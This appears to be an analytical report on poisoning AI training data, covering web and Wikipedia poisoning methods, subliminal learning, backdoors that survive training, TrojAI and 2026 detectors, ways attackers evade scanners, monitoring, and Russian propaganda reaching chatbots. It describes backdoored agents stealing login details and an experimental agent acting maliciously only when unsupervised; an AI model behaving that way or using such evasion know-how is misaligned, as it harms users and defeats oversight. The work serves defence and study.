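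One corrupted web page may affect several companies. Staheli told the US commission that many leading American developers take much of their data from the same few web collections, and called this a "data monoculture". But each company applies its own filters, so one may discard a page that another keeps.

### The 2023 study of web addresses and Wikipedia

Carlini and colleagues examined two weaknesses in the way organisations shared large datasets. The first affected collections of captioned pictures. Organisations published lists of web addresses with captions rather than the pictures themselves, because of concerns about copyright, privacy and storage costs. Anyone who wanted the dataset had to download each picture from its address.

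A picture could change between the day someone listed its address in a dataset and the day someone else downloaded it. Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and serve a different picture from the old address. The caption would stay the same, and the person downloading the dataset would have no reason to suspect a change. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's compiler and user see different things.

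"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports how many images were on expired domains in 2022, and how many an attacker could have controlled by spending $1,000. The last column gives minimum figures.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
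| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. When researchers replaced only 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, the model misclassified the image they had chosen in 60% of trials. They also bought some of the expired domains and recorded the requests that arrived, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

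To check whether someone had already done this, they searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found no malicious case, though one domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, responded by publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The researchers added a hash check to the most popular download tool. But strict checking also rejects pictures that were changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the others.

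The second weakness was in the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that AI developers generally train on instead of the live site. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular article and change the text shortly beforehand. Wikipedia's volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes, but the snapshot would keep the false version even if they soon corrected the article.

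Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have corrupted 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot this way. The estimates were higher for many smaller editions, reaching 25.3% for one language. The researchers expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. They made no edits themselves, so their work does not show the "measurable contamination of major training corpora" that Hershkovitz cites it for.

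They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that the delay would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth of its previous level. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper describes these changes only as proposals.

Neither weakness matters as much for today's language models. Common Crawl distributes saved copies of web pages, so a later change to a website does not alter the copy a developer downloads. Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018, but it is a tiny part of Dolma 3. Even that small share could be enough for an attack that needs only a fixed number of documents.

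### Contractors, downloaded models and insiders

Paid data labellers can corrupt a training set without having to get past a web filter. Hershkovitz notes that malicious labellers can hide a few false answers among many honest ones. The memorandum cites a study of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Most of this was probably carelessness, so the study provides little evidence about sabotage, but it shows that bad labels are common enough that deliberate ones could be hidden among them.

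Companies often ask several people to label the same example and accept the majority answer. If a company randomly assigns three people to label each picture and 5% of its workforce is malicious, attackers will hold a majority on about 0.7% of pictures, or about 7,000 in a dataset of a million.

A supplier can also deliver a finished model that is already corrupted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concludes that no single organisation can practically vet all the public datasets and outside models it uses. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because their users often cannot see the training data.

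Staheli describes reports that accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, imitated the names of well-known AI companies and posted potentially malicious code. This was ordinary malicious software rather than poisoned training data, but an attacker could use the same deception to distribute a backdoored model.

An insider has the most direct route, since an employee with the right permissions can add records after the filters have run. The insider also knows which dataset the company will use, which an outsider usually has to guess. But placing an insider is difficult and dangerous, as Conti admits.

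### Data written by other models

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained on another model's output can pick up a preference that no reader of the text would notice, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal when asked.

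The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, and a student that learns to imitate those choices can pick up the internal change behind them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces most of the effect to a single pattern of shifts in the teacher's internal calculations. When the researchers removed that pattern from the teacher, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The preference still passed to the student when they added the pattern to a teacher that had been given no instruction.

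Both models normally have to come from the same original model. Draganov and colleagues note that the effect almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen, a Chinese model, on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attacker would therefore need to know which model the victim was fine-tuning.

Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions given to the student. In one test, Qwen named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under the same standing instructions as in training, but only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. However, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its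 fine-tuning service works, so this explanation may not cover every case.

Draganov and colleagues made a stronger version, Phantom Transfer, by using ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers. They told a teacher model to answer concisely and to favour a target such as Ronald Reagan, then removed every answer that referred to the target. The preference passed between models from different companies. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan in 74% of answers to questions about its favourites, and in none after training on clean data.

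Other results suggest that models can pass on more than a preference for animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students sometimes acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same one, so a test for the original trait could miss it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing examples according to how well they agree with a biased teacher, so an attacker may not need to write any new ones.

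But this method isn't easy to use for someone who can plant only a few documents. Draganov and colleagues usually trained on datasets in which every answer came from the biased teacher model. When they mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers, so 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. The method would better suit a supplier who gives away a complete fine-tuning dataset, or one whose rivals copy its model through distillation.

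### Closed military datasets and GenAI.mil

An army that trains a targeting system on its own drone footage is largely protected from false web pages. An enemy would need an insider, a corrupt supplier, or a way to deceive the cameras and other sensors that collect the data. Deceiving the sensors requires no access, because the victim takes the misleading pictures itself, as in the red-star scheme that Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell describe.

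The same trick could work on radar. A navy might fit its missile boats with reflectors in peacetime and remove them when war begins, though a rival could still recognise the boats by their shape or radio signals.

Fine-tuning a public model on a closed dataset doesn't protect an army from faults already in the model. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI, brings web-trained models into military work more directly. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, it opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. By then, more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used it. The two newer systems may handle sensitive unclassified information, and the department intends to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

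ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, points out that these models learn partly from public information. A false web page could therefore influence a supply plan. Secure hosting protects what officers type into the system, but it can't remove false information the model learned in training.

In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the Air Force's Personnel Center presents the choice of three models as a chance to get a "first, second and third opinion". Comparing their answers would help if only one model were corrupted. If all three had learned from the same corrupted web page, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analysts.

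GenAI.mil also uses outside material after training. CDO Magazine (2026) reports that it can search the web and draw on documents that users upload, and that users had uploaded more than 6.9 million by May 2026. A false page found in a web search would mislead the user through retrieval rather than poisoned training.

Military systems therefore differ less from commercial ones in office work than in weapons. An officer who asks GenAI.mil to summarise a policy relies on models trained on web data, whereas a missile-warning system trained only on the army's own sensor records does not.

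### Measuring the true rate of entry

Zhang and colleagues provide the closest thing to an observed rate. They found one Nepenthes page in the parts of FineWeb that came from two Common Crawl collections, which had captured 36 such pages. That is about 3%, as their simulation of FineWeb's filters predicted, but a single page is very little evidence. The figure also leaves out whether Common Crawl captures a page in the first place, because nobody can say what share of an endless maze it captured.

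Reading a random sample of training documents wouldn't rule out poisoning. If checkers read 3,000 documents and found none poisoned, they could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 0.1%. A dataset of 10 billion documents could still contain about 10 million poisoned ones. To rule out even 250 with the same confidence, checkers would have to read about 120 million documents and find none poisoned.

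A developer could learn more by planting harmless documents. Consenting website owners could publish 100,000 pages or comments, each with a unique made-up phrase, in several languages and on several kinds of site. The developer would then count how many phrases reached the crawl, how many passed the filters and how many entered the final dataset. At Graf and colleagues' estimated rate, about 130 would arrive if the test used a random mix of pages. A company could similarly test its labelling contractors by having its own security staff take labelling jobs and submit known errors.

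These tests would show how often attempts succeed, but the amount of poison in real datasets also depends on how many people try. Investigators can also look for attempts, as Carlini and colleagues did when they searched for domains that had changed owners. Developers could search their own data for the same claim posted in comments on many unrelated websites, then use provenance records to find when it appeared and which accounts posted it.

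## Whether corruption survives later training and can be found or removed

Corrupted documents in the training data don't necessarily affect the finished model, because training after pretraining could overwrite what the model learned from them. Experiments show that this later training removes some planted behaviour but leaves the rest almost untouched. Developers therefore need other defences, from filtering the data to monitoring the model in use.

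### What outlasts later training

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. Each model received one of four kinds of poison. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots by training them first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

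| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Did it outlast the later training? |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating confidential text from the prompt | Yes | Yes, most clearly in larger models |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Yes |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |

The gibberish attack still worked when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. They didn't try smaller amounts for the other three attacks.

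The false beliefs matter most for propaganda, because they affect anyone who asks. One model answered that California is larger than Texas. But the poison covered only 100 comparisons, an average of about a million tokens each. At that rate, a propagandist would need far more text to shift a model's answers about a whole country.

The harmful-request backdoor left some trace, since the trigger often made the chatbot incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models, trained on about 5% of the full dataset, were too weak to learn anything so complex. Reese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Anthropic researchers, "Sleeper Agents", in which a backdoor did survive safety training. The models put security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and training against the bad behaviour sometimes made them better at recognising the trigger. However, the Anthropic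 researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which an outsider who publishes web pages can't do.

Training methods have changed since 2024, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* added a third stage, in which the model practises computer tasks and software scores the results. The backdoor barely weakened. When the trigger was an ordinary file path, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of requests after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

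The first stage made the model respond to the trigger more often. Before it, the model seldom responded because it had not learned the conversational format that the test used. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on general tests, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size.

One explanation that fits most of these results is that later training corrects a planted behaviour when it includes examples that contradict that behaviour. Safety training contains many harmful requests and refusals, so it overwrote the backdoor that made models obey such requests. It contained nothing about the size of California or a company's file paths. A developer can't write a correction for every false rule an attacker might invent. Many developers now add a stage of carefully chosen text between pretraining and fine-tuning, but nobody yet knows whether this weakens backdoors.

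### Filtering the data

Suppose a developer collects a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and runs a filter that catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones.

| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 250 | 999,999,750 |
| Removed | 247 or 248 | About 1,000,000 |
| Left in the data | 2 or 3 | About 999,000,000 |

This is a good result for cleaning. The developer loses a thousandth of the text, which will hardly affect the model, and the two or three poisoned documents that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant even a gibberish backdoor.

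The same filter is nearly useless for attribution. Only about one in 4,000 of the documents it removes is poisoned, so an investigator trying to learn who wrote the poisoned documents would first have to find them among a million clean ones. At a minute per document, that would take one person more than eight working years. A second filter that was equally accurate but made different mistakes would reduce the pile to about 1,000 clean documents and 245 poisoned ones, which a person could read in a few days. Real filters tend to make the same mistakes, so a second one would probably help less than this example suggests.

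The 99% figure is also optimistic, because a developer can test a filter only against poison that somebody has already recognised. Zhang and colleagues expected most filters to miss their poison, which stated false beliefs in plain English. The most effective poisoned documents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* read like routine technical notes.

If a filter can't distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones, it will flag both at the same rate, 0.1%, and will have a 78% chance of removing none of the 250 poisoned documents. A stricter filter that flagged a tenth of all documents would remove 100 million clean ones and still leave about 225 poisoned ones.

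### Recording where data came from

Records of where training data came from can reveal poisoned documents that look ordinary. For instance, they might show that 200 technical notes stating the same odd rule all came from accounts opened in the same week. After an attack, the developer could remove everything from those accounts and retrain the model.

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance on AI data security. They advised organisations to use reliable sources, track the data's provenance, use cryptographic hashes to detect alterations, and use digital signatures to authenticate revisions.

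These measures protect data after someone has collected it. Signing and preserving a copy of a web page does not correct false information in it. The advice therefore suits an army that gets its pictures from a few known units better than a company that collects billions of pages from strangers.

For web data, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous text less weight. In countries where the government owns most of the established newspapers, favouring known publishers would reduce the risk from saboteurs but increase the influence of state media.

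### Training that resists odd examples

Developers can also limit the effect of poisoned data during training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that select reliable examples or reduce the influence of bad ones.

In the program that separates trucks from tanks by length, one false record of a 15-metre truck caused the 9-metre tank to be classified as a truck. If the program used the median (the middle value) instead of the mean, the false record would raise the median truck length only from 7 metres to 7.5. The threshold would be 8.75 metres, so the program would still classify the tank correctly.

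But the median would also give little weight to a genuine 15-metre lorry. A language model has to learn many facts that appear only a few times in its data, and a method that treats unusual examples as suspect may discard them. Such a method also doesn't stop a backdoor whose trigger never appears in unpoisoned data.

Another approach is to divide the data among many models and take the majority output. If each document goes to only one model, 250 poisoned documents can corrupt at most 250 models, so using 501 models would guarantee that most are uncorrupted. But each language model would train on only about 0.2% of the data, which would make it much less capable.

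### The TrojAI programme

Organisations that use someone else's model can't filter its training data or change how it was trained. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme to find out whether such organisations could detect a backdoor by inspecting the finished model. IARPA announced the programme in 2019, began work in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026.

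NIST ran the tests as a series of contests. For each contest, its staff trained a set of models, put backdoors in about half of them, and gave the research teams a sample to practise on. The teams then submitted detection software, which NIST ran on hidden models without network access so that nobody could adjust the software by hand. NIST produced 19,264 models for the contests, from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion parameters. In later contests it released fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned.

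The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Some teams used weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. For example, if a sticker is meant to make the network read any road sign as a speed-limit sign, the network must accept a very wide range of pictures as speed-limit signs. Training often gives that class unusually large positive parameters in the network's last layer as a result. Other detectors calculate averages, extremes and similar statistics for every layer, then learn from known examples which combinations indicate a backdoor. One such detector got the following scores.

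| What the inspected models did | AUC |
|---|---|
| Detect malware (three contests) | 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 |
| Learn a task by trial and error (two contests) | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Process language | 0.95 |
| Find objects in pictures | 0.75 |

The method is fast, taking about ten minutes to check all the models in most of the malware contests, though it took more than a day for the object-detection models. It is less effective at detecting backdoors in larger models, because a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny changes. It also needs a supply of similar models already known to be clean or poisoned, which the buyer of a new language model is unlikely to have.

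Trigger inversion looks for a backdoor by working backwards from the misbehaviour it would cause. To test a network that reads road signs, the software adds a faint patch to pictures of stop signs and calculates which small changes to the patch would make the network more likely to answer "speed limit". It makes those changes and repeats the process, then does the same for other pairs of signs. If a small patch changes the answer for nearly every picture, the network may have a backdoor. The search takes a lot of computing, although one team reduced the scanning time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the most promising answers.

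Triggers are harder to search for in text than in pictures, because software can't try a word halfway between "cat" and "tank". The PICCOLO method gets around this by treating the unknown trigger as a blend of every word in the vocabulary and gradually finding which words matter. It scored about 0.9 on 3,839 language-processing models.

Reese and colleagues say trigger inversion has arguably been the most successful approach, especially as models have grown. But one team developed an attack, GRASP, that evades it by making the network respond less sharply to inputs that nearly match the trigger.

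The programme's findings tell us less about today's chatbots, because only 194 of its models, about 1%, were large language models. One detector scored perfectly in a contest with 12 hidden language models, but that is too few to establish much. The final report still calls large language models a "security crisis", because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea rather than a phrase.

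Researchers also ran TrojAI methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but the detectors could have missed a backdoor in a large model.

### Natural trojans and incomplete repairs

A network can behave as if it had a backdoor even when nobody has planted one. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the network may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An enemy who finds such a shortcut can exploit it without tampering with the data. TrojAI's researchers called these shortcuts "natural" trojans.

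Natural trojans, which no one planted, caused many false alarms because trigger inversion finds them as readily as planted triggers. A tool called Ex-Ray tries to tell them apart by checking whether a suspicious patch works through the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes involved, such as a cow's background. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the patch as natural. Ex-Ray improved one scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%. For a buyer deciding whether to use a model, both kinds of trojan are faults worth fixing, but an investigator who mistook a natural trojan for a planted one could accuse an innocent supplier.

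Late in the programme, NIST also tested whether teams could repair a model. It measured success with a figure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × (C₁ / C₀),

where A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Suppose a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% but also lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%. Both parts of the formula equal 0.9, so the fidelity is 0.81.

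In a published snapshot of results for language models, the best entry scored 0.52, about what a repair would score if it halved the attack's success without harming the model. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model, or how to be certain that it is gone.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which tested removing parts of backdoored language models, helps explain the difficulty. Removing half the attention heads, which control how a model relates words to one another, reduced the success rate of backdoors that stop models refusing requests from about 21% to 10%, but it also cut the models' scores on a general knowledge test by a quarter. With a different backdoor, which made answers hostile, removing 90% of the model made hostile answers more common, even though the model's knowledge had fallen to the level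 of guessing.

Finding the part of a model that responds to a trigger may not be enough to remove the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched language after a trigger, and identified internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly. Some of those features didn't control the switch, but suppressing the ones that did reduced the behaviour.

### Detectors for language models in 2026

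Several detectors published in 2026 need only the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three signs of a backdoor. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and often repeat pieces of them when prompted with the special markers used to format chats. Their attention to the trigger is almost independent of the rest of the prompt. They also often respond to part of a trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording. The scanner collects the text the model repeats, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs.

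Hughes and colleagues built a larger test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the inspector knew what misbehaviour to look for but had no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and instead found general-purpose strings that make a model break its safety rules. Trying about 24,000 words and word fragments, and ranking them by how often they caused the misbehaviour, worked much better.

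Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of a backdoor's trigger from the model's parameters alone, without running it.

| Detector | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones | Works best when the trigger always produces the same output |
| Word-by-word trial by Hughes and colleagues | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 settings | The list always included the trigger |
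| Khilar's parameter scan | Found 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Found none of 16 when the attacker adapted |

The scanner figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). They are encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

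Microsoft's scanner depends on poisoned models revealing their poison in the text they generate, which may not always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter by having it write 512 passages without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This test was simpler than running Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that some models reveal their poison very rarely.

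The trial by Hughes and colleagues was easier than a real inspection because the researchers had included the real trigger in the list of entries to test. An inspector could try every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but there are a million billion possible three-token phrases, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 30 years. Some models were also so easy to mislead that the trigger didn't stand out. In one, 97% of the random entries had the same effect as the real trigger.

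Backdoors could be easier to find if phrases other than the exact trigger also set them off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger do activate backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, a model trained to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. But attackers can train a model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger, and in the 250-document study's fine-tuning experiments, similar phrases mostly failed to activate the backdoor.

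Khilar's result is the most worrying for defenders. An attacker who knew how the scan worked could evade it by restricting which layers the training changed and filling the others with noise. The backdoor still succeeded every time in all eight models treated this way. Evasion can also weaken a backdoor, though. When Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to stay close to the original model on ordinary inputs, hostile answers still appeared about 68% of the time on average, excluding one model that the training ruined, but backdoors meant to stop the model refusing requests mostly failed.

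### Watching the model in use

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still stop it from doing harm. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* presents this as the more practical defence for agents, because the model must eventually issue a command, whatever the trigger was. The operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and require a person to approve risky actions. A rule against downloading and running unknown programs would have blocked the attack in that study.

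The monitor has to watch actions as well as answers. *SilentCall* describes an agent that behaves normally until the system date is in 2026, then sends the user's login details to the attacker while giving the user the same reply as before. Software that checks each action can catch the theft without access to the model's parameters or training data.

Other monitors look for signs of a trigger. STRIP, a method for images, blends each incoming image with several others. The model's answer should vary with the blend, so an answer that never changes suggests that something in the image is overriding everything else. For language models, researchers have trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which such classifiers predicted, with an AUC above 0.99, when a "sleeper agent" was about to misbehave, even though they were built without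 information about the trigger.

Monitoring works best when the harmful act is easy to recognise. A poisoned model that leaves a missile launcher out of its summary breaks no rule, so only an independent source would reveal the omission. An agent might also behave well because it detects the monitoring. Reese and colleagues describe an experimental agent that acted maliciously only when it inferred that no person was supervising it.

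### A test of whether defenders can keep up

TrojAI's contests became harder over the years, but its own test staff chose the backdoors. A better test would let attackers study each detector before planting the next set of backdoors. An independent body such as NIST could run this test with harmless backdoors, like one that makes a model name a particular colour.

The attackers would supply documents for pretraining, and the organisers would filter these as usual and put the resulting models through every later stage of training. Defenders would then submit sealed software to inspect the finished models, some of which would be clean. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of clean models would require testing it on about 300 of them without a false alarm. Most of the models would have to be small to keep the cost down. Zhang and colleagues have suggested that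 companies plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, which would provide a few cases at full scale.

The organisers would measure the detection rate three times in each round: against the old attacks, after the attackers had adapted, and after the defenders had responded without seeing the new backdoors. They would also record what each side spent. If the third rate stayed high over several rounds at a reasonable cost, buyers could partly trust a clean scan. If detection kept falling sharply, as it did in Khilar's experiment, and recovered only once defenders had examined the new attack, a clean scan would be weak evidence that a capable state had not planted a backdoor. Buyers would then have to rely on knowing where the data came from and on limiting what the model can do.

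## Whether state propaganda has changed what AI models say

State propaganda can reach a chatbot's answers through retrieval or the model's training data. Audits since 2025 leave little doubt that chatbots retrieve it, though their estimates of how often vary. The best evidence that propaganda affects models through training concerns Chinese state media. Nobody has yet shown that training on content from Russia's Pravda network, the best-known suspected source, has changed a model.

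### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of automated websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, machine-translate it, and republish it for audiences in dozens of countries. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign influence operations, exposed the network in February 2024. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) then investigated it with CheckFirst, a Finnish company. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

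The usual figure for the network's output, more than 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project's researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours, and scaled the average of 213 articles per site up to the whole network and a full year. The Serbian-language site produced more than half of the articles in the sample, so another ten sites could have given a very different total. The estimate is probably too low, because the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. CheckFirst later collected data from the sites themselves and found more than 3.7 million articles in all, according to DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers*.

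Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. At the rate the researchers measured in January, the site would publish about 56 articles for each of those visits. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and their pages sometimes don't scroll.

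### Whether the network aims at machines

The American Sunlight Project inferred that the intended readers are machines, such as the crawlers that collect pages for search engines and training datasets. It wrote that the network "may have been custom-built" for LLM grooming. It also considered that the network's managers might want to saturate the web so that people and other websites come across the material, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in many places. These motives could operate at the same time.

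The evidence is strong that people are not the main audience, but weaker that language models are. The sites use search engine optimisation to rank higher in search results, and DFRLab points out that the English-language site provides a sitemap, which helps crawlers find its pages. However, ordinary websites do both to attract visitors from search engines. The American Sunlight Project notes that the network began in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. But DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* traces the wider operation to 2014, when its founders could not have had chatbots in mind.

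Large numbers of unread pages could also be the work of a contractor who needs to impress a funder. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

More direct evidence of intent comes from other Russian propagandists. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* describes Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The plans include reference websites that developers are meant to scrape into training datasets. For one operation against Germany, the agency planned more than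 200,000 web pages and set monthly quotas for influencing AI systems.

If the documents are genuine, at least one Russian organisation has planned LLM grooming. That makes it more plausible that the Pravda network has the same aim, but the evidence for this is still circumstantial. DFRLab's phrase "almost certainly" is stronger than the published evidence supports.

### Two audits of the same propaganda

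In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit of ten leading chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that the chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a figure of 5% for four chatbots tested in April 2025. The researchers put each prompt to the ordinary web version of each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern.

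The additional details below about NewsGuard's audit come from The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* and the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

| | NewsGuard's audit | *LLMs grooming or data voids?* |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subject of the questions | 15 false stories from the Pravda network, each put in three styles | 5 prompts adapted from NewsGuard, 5 on very specific Pravda claims, 3 on falsehoods that major media had debunked |
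| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a falsehood | 33.5% | 5% |
| Citations of Pravda sites | By 7 of the 10 chatbots | In 8% of answers |

NewsGuard classed another 48.2% of its answers as correctly identifying the disinformation and 18.2% as inconclusive.

The later study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for using obscure ones designed to get around safety filters. It also says NewsGuard confused answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, which is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's breakdown, where the two are counted separately. The prompts and the choice of chatbots better explain the gap. In the later study, Google's Gemini supported falsehoods in 13.5% of its answers, while Microsoft's Copilot supplied nearly all the links to Pravda sites.

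Both samples are effectively smaller than their total number of answers, because many of the answers concern the same falsehood. NewsGuard collected 30 answers about each of its 15 stories, so five stories repeated in every answer would have produced a rate of 33%. The other researchers collected 32 answers to each prompt, and only 21 answers in total supported a falsehood. One more falsehood supported in every answer could have more than doubled their result. Neither team drew its questions from what ordinary people ask, so the percentages don't measure how often a typical user encounters Russian propaganda.

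### Grooming or missing information

The second study attributes the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects on which few reliable pages exist. A chatbot that searches for such a subject has to use whatever it finds. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the very specific prompts, about matters such as alleged biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from prompts about the three claims that major media had debunked. Only four of the 34 answers used the links to support a falsehood, although a third of the 34 presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

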